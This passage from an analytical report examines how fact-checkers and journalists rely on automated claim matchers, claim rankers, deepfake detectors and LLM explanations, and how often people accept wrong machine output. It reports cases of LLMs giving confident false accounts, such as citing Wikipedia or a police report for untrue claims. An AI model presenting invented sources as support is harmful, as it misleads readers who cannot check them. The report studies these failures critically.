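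Researchers also have trouble measuring recall. Vykopal and colleagues pointed out that measuring it would require comparing every post with every fact-check, or nearly six billion pairs in their source data. Instead, they had people label 16,000 pairs that an embedding model had already retrieved, and only 16% were relevant. If a newsroom displayed such a list unfiltered, its staff would get used to rejecting suggestions, and some would probably stop reading them.

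A newsroom can easily log how often its reviewers accept a match, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how carefully they check. The careful reviewer in the example accepts 85% of suggestions. A reviewer who rejected 15% at random would have the same rate but would let through about 25 of the 30 wrong matches. An editor could tell the two apart by rechecking a sample of their decisions or by adding a few matches known to be wrong.

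### Squash, and the people Duke added to it

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre in North Carolina, built a matcher called Squash to put fact-checks on screen during live speeches and debates. Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, led the work. Adair (2021) explained in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* that Squash sent the audio to Google's speech-to-text service, used ClaimBuster to pick out sentences that seemed worth checking, and searched a database of published fact-checks for each one. If it found a match, a summary appeared within seconds.

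Some of Squash's matches were bizarre. In the first test, it matched Donald Trump's remark about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about the bureaucracy of road permits, because both contained the word "years". The speech-to-text step also made errors, such as turning a "powerful storm" that swept through Iowa into "armpit sweat".

The team therefore built Gardener, an interface that let an editor review matches before the audience saw them. Poynter reported in 2020 that it offered the editor three candidate fact-checks, and Adair noted that the editor could also reject them all. He wrote that this helped a lot, but didn't say how many matches were accepted or rejected. An editor can easily spot a wrong match, such as one linking road permits to the moon, but has little time during a live debate to look for a relevant fact-check that the matcher missed.

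Squash also stayed idle for long stretches. During a news conference by Joe Biden, it found two matches in more than an hour. Christopher Guess, the lead technologist, attributed this to a shortage of published fact-checks. He was probably right, since the database held only about 60,000 claims in 2020 and about a third of them concerned American politics. But an editor looking at an empty screen can't tell whether no fact-check exists or the matcher has failed to find it. A bigger database would ease the shortage, but it would also contain more near matches. When Pikuliak and colleagues enlarged their store from 100 fact-checks to 2,100, a multilingual embedding model performed worse relative to simple keyword matching in several languages, which suggested that it was giving high scores to irrelevant fact-checks.

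*Fact-checking automation* (Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche, 2024) examined Duke and Full Fact through observation and five interviews with project leaders and technical staff in 2022 and 2023. Mark Stencel, Duke's co-director, told the researchers that politicians may use very similar words to say something slightly different, so the team labelled the pop-ups as related fact-checks, not as verdicts on what the speaker had just said. The study also identified a risk that viewers who see corrections on some claims will assume the others are correct, in which case the audience would make the omission error as well as the newsroom.

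Duke ended four years of work on Squash in 2021 without making it ready for regular broadcast. The Duke Reporters' Lab is still active, and its *2026 census* (2026) recorded continuing losses among fact-checking projects under funding pressure. Full Fact turned its tools into a product. In 2025, the newsletter News Machines described Full Fact as licensing software to organisations abroad while its own journalists wrote every article.

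### What a ranked queue leaves out

Claim ranking is simpler. The software sorts statements by score, and people read from the top until they run out of time. ClaimBuster scores statements from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on transcripts of American presidential debates from 1960 to 2012, in which students and other volunteers had marked the sentences that seemed checkable.

The labels in such training data are opinions. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey of the research, calls a claim's priority a subjective decision, and *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?* (2023) cites evidence that estimates vary substantially with how researchers word the labelling question. The sentence alone may also give a model too little information. Cunliffe-Jones (2026) proposes choosing claims by their risk of harm, judged from the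 claim itself, the audience's response to it and the context where the harm might occur. A model that reads only the sentence has no access to the last two. Claims made partly in pictures are harder still. Van der Meer, Korshunov and colleagues (2025) found in *HintsOfTruth* that detection methods struggle with them, and with varied subjects and synthetic content.

In another invented example, 5,000 statements come in during a day and 50 of them deserve a check. The team reads the top 100, which include 30 of the 50. It discards the 70 poor suggestions in a few minutes, but never sees the other 20 claims that deserved a check, which are among the 4,900 unread statements. Random sampling is a poor way to find them, because a sample of 100 unread statements would contain none of the 20 about two times in three. An easier test is to take claims that reached the newsroom by another route, such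 as readers' tips or other organisations' fact-checks, and look up where the ranker had placed them. Duke's researchers did something similar informally when they compared ClaimBuster's scores for political speeches with the statements that national fact-checkers had chosen. The test only finds misses that somebody else has noticed.

Duke also tried ranking statements in daily use. Adair, Stencel and colleagues (2019) reported in *The human touch in automated fact-checking* on automated emails sent to fact-checkers at The Washington Post, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and other national newsrooms. During the 2018 midterm campaign, each email listed the 25 top-scoring statements from CNN transcripts and 25 from political Twitter accounts. From January to August, the emails led to 11 published fact-checks. Even if they had listed only 25 statements a day, fewer than one in 500 statements would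 have led to a published fact-check.

A low rate was inevitable, since no newsroom can check 25 claims a day, but the fact-checkers also paid less attention to the emails as the campaign got busier. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Drobnic Holan, said she knew on opening an email that "three-fourths of it is not going to be of interest", and that she tended not to open them when busy. Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post no longer looked every day. Eugene Kiely of FactCheck.org still looked nearly every day, but most closely when work was slow. The emails were easy to skip, and some of the fact-checkers had learned from false alarms to expect little from them. In other interviews, deadlines pushed fact-checkers towards tools, but here they left less time to use one.

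Duke responded by adding a person to this system too. In North Carolina, a journalist read ClaimBuster's top 50 claims each day, deleted the irrelevant ones and emailed the rest to a local newspaper with a note on why they might be worth checking. Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), by Adair and Stencel, credits these emails with many published fact-checks. It also describes a statement by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company that had already appeared in the automated alerts, where it evidently went unnoticed. The Milwaukee Journal Sentinel published a fact-check only after Duke's staff contacted the paper personally.

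The North Carolina journalist could improve ClaimBuster's list by removing claims, but this could not recover any that ClaimBuster had scored too low. Duke's student researchers could recover such claims because they searched independently and added what they found to her emails. The comparison with the national alerts is loose because the local project had run for only about seven weeks and its staff had more personal contact with the reporters.

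Other organisations have made more use of such systems. Chequeado, in Argentina, started roughly one in five of its fact-checks from a claim its bot had detected, according to a 2019 Poynter article cited in AllSides' *Fact-checkers use automation to maximize their impact* (2021). Full Fact told Larraz and colleagues that before 2019 it had identified around 100 checkable claims a day, and that it could now review about 100,000. Software must be doing that reviewing, since a person who read one claim every five seconds for eight hours would get through fewer than 6,000. Staff could read all 100 claims and disagree with the software's order, but with 100,000 that order largely determines which claims they see. Larraz and colleagues found few quantitative indicators of how such tools affect daily work.

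### Sixteen fact-checkers choosing claims

Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, watched 14 full-time journalists and two researchers with fact-checking experience use a ranking tool to search about 500 old tweets about COVID-19 for claims worth checking. The sessions were online and lasted 90 minutes. Seven participants were in the United States, three in India, two each in South Africa and Nepal, and one each in Britain and Australia.

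Each participant used two versions of the tool. One ranked tweets by a single "checkworthy" score. The other gave four scores, for whether a claim was verifiable, likely false, likely harmful and of interest to the public, and let participants weight each one with a slider. The models behind the scores were correct about 70–75% of the time. Participants could also describe their own filter in words, which an LLM applied.

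With each version, participants collected interesting claims and then chose the best three. With the four sliders, they found an average of 2.06 of those three before adding their own filter, compared with 1.44 with the single score. They also preferred the four sliders, and two described the tool they used every day as a black box. But participants judged their own choices, so the result shows that they liked more of what they found with the sliders. It doesn't show whether they missed fewer important claims. The tweets already had human labels, so a later study could count the ones participants never reached.

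Another result in the paper suggests the opposite. Before choosing their final three, and without their own filters, participants made about 84 selections with the single score, covering 63 different claims, and 87 with the four sliders, covering only 43. The two versions used different tweets, which may explain the gap, and the researchers suggest that people spent more time reading results when they had fewer sliders to explore. If the effect is real, giving fact-checkers more control made their choices overlap more, and several newsrooms using one tool could all neglect the same material.

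The recorded slider settings also differed from participants' earlier ratings. Participants had rated public interest 4.5 out of 5 for importance, slightly above verifiability at 4.44. When they used the sliders, they gave verifiability an average weight of 0.77 out of 1 and public interest only 0.39. The three participants from India put harm first, and one said his organisation would respond to a very harmful claim with balancing opinions even if nobody could strictly fact-check it. A ranker built around verifiability would rank such claims lower for him.

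A missed claim matters more when a newsroom has fewer other ways of finding it. Two participants in Liu and colleagues' study said that almost all the claims they checked came from monitoring or fact-checking tools, eight put the share at 60–90%, and six at 40–60%. These shares are probably higher than average because the researchers deliberately recruited from organisations with technology partners. But in *AI and Automation's Role in Iberian Fact-checking Agencies*, Gonçalves, Torre and colleagues (2024) report that all four specialist agencies in Spain and Portugal said automation had become crucial for monitoring social networks.

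Some of these tools belong to the platforms whose content the fact-checkers examine. Meta gave its partners a ranked list of posts, and fact-checkers complained in a 2020 Full Fact report that they could not tell how the list combined user reports with popularity. Liu and colleagues list both that partnership and CrowdTangle, a widely used monitoring tool, as suspended by the time they published. They also cite earlier research in which fact-checkers suspected that platforms often left false stories with high advertising revenue off the lists. To test that suspicion, fact-checkers would have to search the platform independently and compare what they found with the list.

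## Do journalists defer to tools that detect fake images and video?

A few do, according to the fullest study of professionals using such a tool, but most go to their human sources first. The study, "Dungeons & Deepfakes" (2024), put 24 American journalists through invented breaking-news stories involving videos that might be deepfakes (media made or altered with AI, typically to show a person saying or doing something they did not). The journalists could use DeFake, a detector that the researchers, from the University of Mississippi and the Rochester Institute of Technology, had built for the profession. The researchers looked at when the journalists used it, what else they checked, and how it affected their decisions to publish.

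### Inside the role-play

Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, played an early trial version of the game during the 2020 American election campaign and described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played an editor at a large news agency. A colleague showed him a tweet with a video in which Elon Musk announced that he was stepping down from Tesla. Morgan could telephone the company, look up the supposed successor's account or search for context, and the researcher running the game told him the result of each choice. Buttons on the screen throughout let him publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing. The number of retweets grew while he hesitated. In the game's scenario, somebody had hacked Musk's account.

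The other two scenarios used videos of Anthony Fauci talking about COVID and of Joe Biden's former campaign manager. Morgan ran DeFake on both, and it rated them as probably fake. He also trusted his gut feeling that the circumstances were off, but added that it is easy to be suspicious in a game where the player expects tricks. The 24 journalists in the main study presumably expected tricks too, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at work and been quicker to believe a "fake" result.

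Most of the 24 journalists began with ordinary verification, such as contacting established sources, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024). They turned to the detector after meeting a barrier such as lack of time. They were more thorough when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied on the detector too much, especially when its result matched their first impression. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), which quotes the study, adds that they also over-relied on it when their other checks were inconclusive.

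Like the staff of Check4Facts, a journalist who uses the tool last has already formed her own view. But she uses it mostly on stories where she has the least other evidence, so she is least likely to notice if it is wrong.

When the detector contradicted their other checks, participants often became less certain. Sometimes its result changed how they saw steps they had already taken and made them suspicious of other characters in the scenario. Counting how often people switch to the detector's answer would miss these effects, which could do as much damage as a switch if the detector is wrong.

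The study had 24 participants and no group that worked through the stories without the tool, so it can't show how often journalists in general rely too much on detectors. The researchers were also testing their own product, but they urged caution about releasing detectors until journalists better understand the limitations.

Saniat Javid Sohrawardi, one of DeFake's developers, later extended the role-play to journalists in Bangladesh. By late 2025 he had concluded from the work in both countries that automation bias and confirmation bias were prevalent, a stronger description than the "few" in the American study. He also found that time pressure, the story's impact and any explicit suspicion about a video affected how journalists used the tool.

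### When the detector agrees with a hunch

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes. It can combine with automation bias when a detector's result matches a journalist's hunch about a video. She stops checking, partly because the result came from a machine and partly because she expected it.

Some reassurance is justified. In an invented example, a journalist's first impression is right for 80 videos in 100, the detector is also right for 80, and their mistakes are unrelated.

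| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First impression right | 64 | 16 |
| First impression wrong | 16 | 4 |

The journalist and the detector agree on 68 of the 100 videos, and 64 of those judgements (94%) are right. If she accepts every agreement and investigates every disagreement until she finds the answer, she makes only four mistakes. In all four, the detector confirmed her hunch, so they are also among the cases she feels surest about.

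The arrangement works less well if the journalist and the detector tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both may wrongly flag a real clip because it is blurred and badly lit. If half of the detector's 20 mistakes were on the 20 videos she misjudged on her own, she would end up with ten mistakes instead of four. She might also take a score of 60% as confirmation if she already suspected the video, but as inconclusive if she didn't.

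Schemmer's measures of reliance would miss all of these mistakes because they exclude every case in which a person's first judgement agrees with the advice. The harm in these cases is that people stop searching too early. To measure it, researchers need to record what people do after they see the result. A role-play suits this well because every telephone call and search is a move in the game.

Sohrawardi has since turned the role-play into an online exercise in which journalists practise verification on AI-generated scenarios. A small pilot of its feasibility and usability suggested that the approach is workable but needs refinement. It is still unknown whether the exercise makes journalists better at overriding a wrong detector. The training in Skitka's experiment reduced only commission errors, so a fair trial of this exercise would have to measure omission errors too.

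### What the percentage means

Fact-checkers complain in interviews that they don't know how to read a detector's percentage, and the mathematics gives them good reason. A typical detector is a neural network trained on files labelled real or synthetic. For each new file it calculates a number, z, which can be positive or negative, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

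A detection tool labels a file "AI-generated" if it scores above a threshold, often 0.5. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the file is synthetic only if the developer has calibrated the scores, so that about 70% of the files scoring 0.7 are synthetic, and only if the newsroom's files resemble the ones used for calibration.

They may differ, to begin with, in how common fakes are. If that is the only difference, a journalist can correct for it using odds:

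odds that the file is synthetic = odds implied by the score × (odds of a fake in the newsroom ÷ odds of a fake in the calibration files)

A score of 96.9% implies odds of about 31 to 1 that a video is synthetic. If half of the calibration files were synthetic but only one in 20 of the newsroom's videos is, the corrected odds are 31 ÷ 19, or about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 62%.

In 2026, the detector Hive gave a score of 96.9% to a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café. The Israeli prime minister had posted it to counter rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him, but users of X shared the score as proof that he was dead. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) reported in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* that other pictures of the same café confirmed the video was authentic, and that someone had apparently applied a filter or light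 edit that blurred the background. Correcting for the rarity of fakes would have made the score less alarming, but it would still have been misleading. The score also had no bearing on whether Netanyahu was alive, which was what people cared about. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, points out that many phones now use AI to adjust light and focus as they take a picture. Even a correct finding that AI has altered a file may therefore mean little.

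Compression also causes problems for detectors. Platforms often shrink and re-encode the pictures people upload, which removes fine detail and adds small distortions. Blachez and colleagues of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The detectors called the photographs AI-generated in ten of the 75 tests, or 13%. ScamAI was wrong about six photographs, ZeroGPT about three and AI or Not about one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. The makers of the three that erred blamed low image quality, including resizing and compression. ZeroGPT's chief executive added that blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can cause false alarms, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these. A detector is therefore likely to do worse on war photographs than on the clean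 portraits common in test sets.

The same audit shows why a newsroom shouldn't choose a detector only because it raises the fewest false alarms. NewsGuard also used AI to change the meaning of each photograph, for example by adding a missile strike. Sightengine, which had flagged none of the real photographs as fake, detected only five of these 15 fakes, while AI or Not detected all of them. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools precisely. A detector that flagged none of the 15 real photographs could still wrongly flag up to about 18% of such photographs in the long run.

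Detectors can also struggle with new generators, because they learn the traces left by the programs that made their training files. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, told Columbia Journalism Review (*Do AI Detection Tools Work?*, 2025) that detectors go out of date if their training data lack the newest types of fake. Audio detectors have the same weakness. In January 2024, a recording spread online of a school principal near Baltimore apparently making racist remarks. A disgruntled employee had made it by cloning his voice. The police called on two forensic experts and consultants to the FBI to establish this, and the county announced the result in April. Local reporters had said the clip was unverified, but their coverage still drew attention to it.

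### Six public tools and an experienced eye

How much an expert should defer to a detector depends on which is right more often. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) compared six free tools with human judgement. Two investigators who had analysed images for law enforcement ran the tests. They were not journalists, but some of the tools, such as InVID & WeVerify, are popular in newsrooms.

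Three of the tools are classifiers that return a label and a confidence score. The other three are forensic platforms that highlight oddities in a picture's compression or noise, which the investigator must interpret. For the human baseline, an investigator judged the 150 images in the classifier test before seeing any results, using only zoom.

| | Type | Images | Right overall | Fakes caught | Real images recognised |
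|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | Human | 150 | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| FaceOnLive | Classifier | 150 | 79% | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind | Classifier | 150 | 68% | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | Classifier | 150 | 66% | 48% | 93% |
| Forensically | Forensic | 100 | 78% | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 100 | 74% | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 100 | 69% | 87% | 38% |

The classifiers rarely labelled a real image fake but missed many fakes, so their "real" verdicts were less reliable than their "fake" ones. By my calculation, about 46% of the images that DecopyAI labelled real were fake, although this depends on the test set, in which 60% of the images were fake. All three classifiers missed all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial program for creating avatars. Confidence scores could stay high when a classifier missed a fake, so a high score did not make a "real"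 verdict more reliable. The forensic platforms led to the opposite mistake. With InVID & WeVerify, the investigators took most of the real photographs for fakes, partly because the platform highlights harmless features such as strong colour contrast.

When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time, and when they disagreed, the investigator was right in 83–89% of cases. If the investigator had deferred to FaceOnLive, the best of the three classifiers, at every disagreement, they would have made about 29 new mistakes and corrected six. This investigator therefore relied on these tools appropriately by overriding them often.

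One investigator's score is weak evidence about experts in general, though, and many of the fakes came from older generators. Matthew Wright, a computer scientist on the DeFake team, said in the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026) that even trained experts struggle with some fakes and that fakes keep improving.

In a study by Natalie Ebner and colleagues, about 2,200 lay participants rated 200 still images of faces and did no better than chance at telling real from fake, according to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*. One algorithm was right about 97% of the time and another about 79%. People did better than the algorithms on video, the University of Florida (2026) reported. A newsroom could therefore reasonably defer to a well-tested detector on a portrait but overrule the same company's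 product on a video.

### When people ignore the detector

Experiments with lay people have often found the opposite of automation bias. *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues in which people judged videos, saw a detector's estimate and could then revise their answers. Participants revised their answers only 24% of the time, and switched between "real" and "fake" only 12% of the time.

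These numbers overstate how much viewers resisted the detector, because people who already agree with a detector have no reason to change their minds. If the viewers were right 70% of the time and the detector 80%, with unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on 38% of the videos. Changing their minds on 12% of the videos would then mean accepting the detector's answer in about a third of the disagreements. Another 2022 experiment, by Boyd and colleagues, is a clearer case of people relying too little on a tool. Participants working with a model that was 90% accurate got only 63% of their answers right, so they would have done much better by copying it.

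Josephs and colleagues tried to make people pay more attention. They recruited 298 people online and showed some of them a written estimate and others a version of the video in which software had exaggerated the flaws, so that a fake face rippled and warped. Participants who saw the altered video followed the signal more often than those who saw the text, and their final answers were more accurate. But both signals were always right, so the experiment could not test whether a warped face would be just as persuasive when the software had distorted a genuine video.

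Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, asked 400 people recruited online to judge 32 faces with each of two detectors, and 390 gave usable answers. The researchers described one detector as wrongly flagging 3% of real images and the other as wrongly flagging 30%. In fact, both were simulations that gave the right label exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing.

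Participants said they distrusted both, rating them 3.75 and 3.62 on a seven-point trust scale. Depending on the condition, they followed "synthetic" labels 53–63% of the time and "real" labels 67–74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues took the gap as a sign that distrust leads people to ignore warnings, but people who tend to think faces are real would produce a similar gap. Averaged over the conditions, participants called a face real about 71% of the time when the detector labelled it real and about 42% of the time when it labelled it synthetic. Each group contained equal numbers of real and synthetic faces, so uninformative labels from a tool participants said they distrusted moved their answers by about 29 percentage points.

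I therefore see this experiment as evidence of over-reliance more than under-reliance. It doesn't show that journalists would be swayed as much, because its participants saw only a face and a label and couldn't call a source or look for other copies of the picture.

### Mistakes that reached the public

The best-documented mistakes of 2025 and 2026 involve members of the public using detectors and chatbots, as with the Netanyahu video, rather than newsrooms or fact-checkers publishing wrong verdicts because of these tools. In the Philippines, people asked a chatbot about a viral photograph of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal, and it failed to identify the picture as fake even though it had generated it (RNZ, 2025). Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Most of the chatbots it asked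 wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but such corrections are little help to a journalist who asks before anyone has published a check.

Fact-checkers use detectors in published work. BanglaFact, a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation, analysed 71 pieces of AI-generated content from July to September 2025 and used tools including Hive Moderation, Sightengine and Deepfake-O-Meter to verify them. If a detector mislabelled an item, other researchers could accept the published verdict and never discover the error, though the use of these tools is not evidence that this happened.

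The lack of known newsroom cases is also less reassuring than it seems, because a correction usually gives the right facts without explaining which tool misled the reporter. A newsroom that wrongly rejects a genuine video may also publish nothing, leaving no article to correct. Rettinger and colleagues advise investigators to record which tools they used, those tools' known limits and how human judgement entered the decision, and to treat each result as tied to the time it was produced, because the tools change. If newsrooms kept such records for videos they rejected as well as those they published, an editor could check, once the truth was known, whether a detector had changed the decision.

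## How often do people follow an AI fact-checking assistant when it is wrong?

In two experiments where an LLM explained an answer, lay people accepted the answer about 60–65% of the time when it was wrong. No published study appears to have measured the rate for professional fact-checkers. The closest experiment included 27 journalists. They moved towards wrong AI ratings less than crowdworkers did, but still became less accurate after seeing those ratings.

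### Why a wrong explanation can be worse than none

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) produced the first clear result for LLMs in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a collection of statements that people wrote from Wikipedia and meant to fool others. One true example is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and the planet has more than 13 moons.

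Sixteen people had no help. Another 16 saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by search software, and 16 more saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, that included its verdict. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one written to support the claim and one to refute it. GPT-3.5 worked from the same ten passages, and when it gave a single explanation, its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

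On average, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with no help. They took 1.0 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.5 with the passages. However, the results differed depending on whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

| Help given | People's accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | People's accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
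| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation were right 35% of the time and gave the same wrong answer as GPT-3.5 the other 65%. People without help gave that wrong answer 51% of the time, so the explanation added about 14 percentage points. This estimate is rough because each person saw only about four wrong explanations, and the true effect could plausibly be from nothing to about 30 points. The 19-point gap between people shown the explanation and people shown the passages is a little more certain.

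People who judge an obscure claim without help are more or less guessing, and participants who had no help reported low confidence. A wrong explanation gives people a reason to guess wrong. Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

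GPT-3.5 was asked to support the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. It wrote that he ranked third according to Wikipedia, though he ranked fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball would have no reason to doubt the explanation. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said a claim about where an American politician died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they probably also contradict themselves less, which would leave readers with fewer clues that an explanation is wrong.

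*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites three other studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely produce complementarity because they don't help people verify the answer. The Torre explanation fits this argument, since to check it the reader would have had to look up the ranking, which they needed to do anyway.

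### Adding passages or a second argument

People who had both the passages and GPT-3.5's explanation were right on only 43% of the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. Those who had both evidently read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim and most said they had based their judgements on them. With 16 people in each group, the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that the explanation added anything useful on those claims.

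The passages also did little to help people catch errors in an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from them. When the ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people's accuracy fell too.

Showing people explanations for and against a claim reduced over-reliance. They were right on 56% of the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong, 21 points more than with the single explanation. But their accuracy on the claims it had got right fell from 87% to 73%, because they now had to choose between two arguments and GPT-3.5 could often produce a good argument for the false side. Their overall accuracy, weighted by how often GPT-3.5's single verdict was right, comes to about 69%, lower than with the passages or the single explanation. Some of their success also came from GPT-3.5 failing to argue opposite sides when it was supposed to. In about 27% of cases,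 people relied on the fact that both explanations had reached the same answer.

The choice between passages and an explanation therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by eight points when GPT-3.5 was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong, so the two would work equally well if the model were right about 70% of the time. Current models are well above that on claims like these, and a newsroom using one would probably reach more correct verdicts, and reach them faster, with explanations. The newsroom's mistakes would still cluster on the claims the model got wrong.

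Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar trade-off in another experiment. The kinds of assistance that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, although evidence-only assistance avoided the harm.

### Journalists and crowdworkers with the same AI

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists on the same eight news stories from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. Participants rated how truthful each story was, saw an AI's rating, and then rated the story again.

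The AI was a simulation, so the researchers controlled its mistakes. It rated six stories correctly, called one true story fake and called one fake story true. The researchers chose clear-cut stories for the two errors so that people would have a fair chance of noticing the mistakes. One version showed only a rating. Another added coloured highlights and a readability score, and a third added a written explanation. People wrote the explanations to represent what a good future system might produce.

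| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 406 crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| 27 journalists | 88% | 89% |

The AI alone scored 75%, so the crowdworkers and the AI did better together than either did alone. The journalists were already better than the AI, and their one-point gain could easily have been due to chance. They had little room to improve, since a score of 88% means judging about seven out of eight stories correctly.

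Journalists reported less trust in the AI than crowdworkers did when it showed only a rating or highlights, though the difference was too small to be reliable when it gave written explanations. Journalists also moved less towards the AI's rating on the two stories it mislabelled. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that journalists were less prone to "blind trust".

That comparison is fair, but the AI's wrong ratings affected the journalists too. After people saw the AI's rating, accuracy in both groups fell on the mislabelled stories and rose on the others. The journalists' average hardly changed because small gains on six stories offset losses on two. The paper doesn't report how many journalists accepted each wrong rating.

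It is also unclear what protected the journalists. The paper credits media literacy, which it describes as significantly higher among them, but its averages on the literacy questionnaire are 5.67 out of 7 for journalists and 5.73 for crowdworkers. People rated their own skills, so the scores may be a poor measure of how well they check a story. Experience may have protected the journalists, or they may have tried harder. At most ten journalists used each version, too few to show whether written explanations made them easier to mislead.

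*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, examined what participants thought of the explanations. (It gives a total of 406 participants, including journalists, which conflicts with the earlier count.) Participants found the system clearer and more useful with highlights or written explanations than with a rating alone. About 20% of those who saw only a rating asked for more explanation, compared with 8% of those who had a written one. But the explanations did not consistently improve performance. Written ones raised the typical score but also widened the spread, so some people did well with them and others did badly. A newsroom that chose a tool by asking staff which version they found most useful would probably choose written explanations without learning whether they made anyone more accurate.

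### What a higher average can hide

Average accuracy often rises when people get help from an LLM. In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 48 lay people questions drawn from 140 Chinese news claims. There were 12 participants in each of four education groups: people who had been to elementary school, people who had been to middle school, undergraduates and master's students. Each group was split across four conditions, with about three people from the group in each condition. Half of the claims dated from before November 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and half from after.

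| | Older claims | Newer claims |
|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 67% | 68% |
| People with web search | 78% | 78% |
| People with GPT-4o | 83% | 78% |
| People with GPT-4o and web search | 85% | 82% |
| GPT-4o alone | 78% | 71% |

The figures for people are simple averages across the four education levels. Help from GPT-4o raised accuracy at every level, and adding web search raised it further. Web search did slightly better than GPT-4o in two of the paper's eight comparisons, although the paper states that GPT-4o consistently beat it. With about three people on each side of a comparison, small differences in either direction mean little.

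Guo and colleagues did not split people's answers by whether GPT-4o was right, so their averages are consistent with very different rates of following wrong advice. For example, people with an elementary education got about 43 of the 70 newer claims right without help and 52 with GPT-4o, which was itself right on about 50. Those 52 correct answers could include 40 of the 50 claims GPT-4o got right and 12 of the 20 it got wrong. In that case the wrong advice did no harm, because people would have got about 12 of those 20 right without help. The 52 could also include all 50 of the claims GPT-4o got right and only two of the 20 it got wrong, which would mean people followed wrong advice nine times in ten.

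The wrong advice could be very persuasive. One false claim in the collection was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. An LLM replied that this was not a rumour, citing a police report and saying that the local government had confirmed the number of victims. The police had found that no such case had occurred. A reader would have to look for the report to notice anything wrong with the answer.

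A more recent experiment reports enough detail to work out how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 lay people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, 30% of which were wrong. Each person had the full article, three relevant passages, or an explanation by GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model. Average accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81% respectively, and the differences could be due to chance. But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of all the answers, compared with 71.5% for people with the article and 64.7% for those with the passages.

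Those numbers imply the following acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong.

| Help given | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% |
| LLM explanation | 98% | 59% |

People given explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people given the article, but they also rejected fewer right ones, so the two groups' averages were close. The two kinds of mistake may matter very differently to a fact-checker, because rejecting a right answer means some extra research, while accepting a wrong one may put an error into print.

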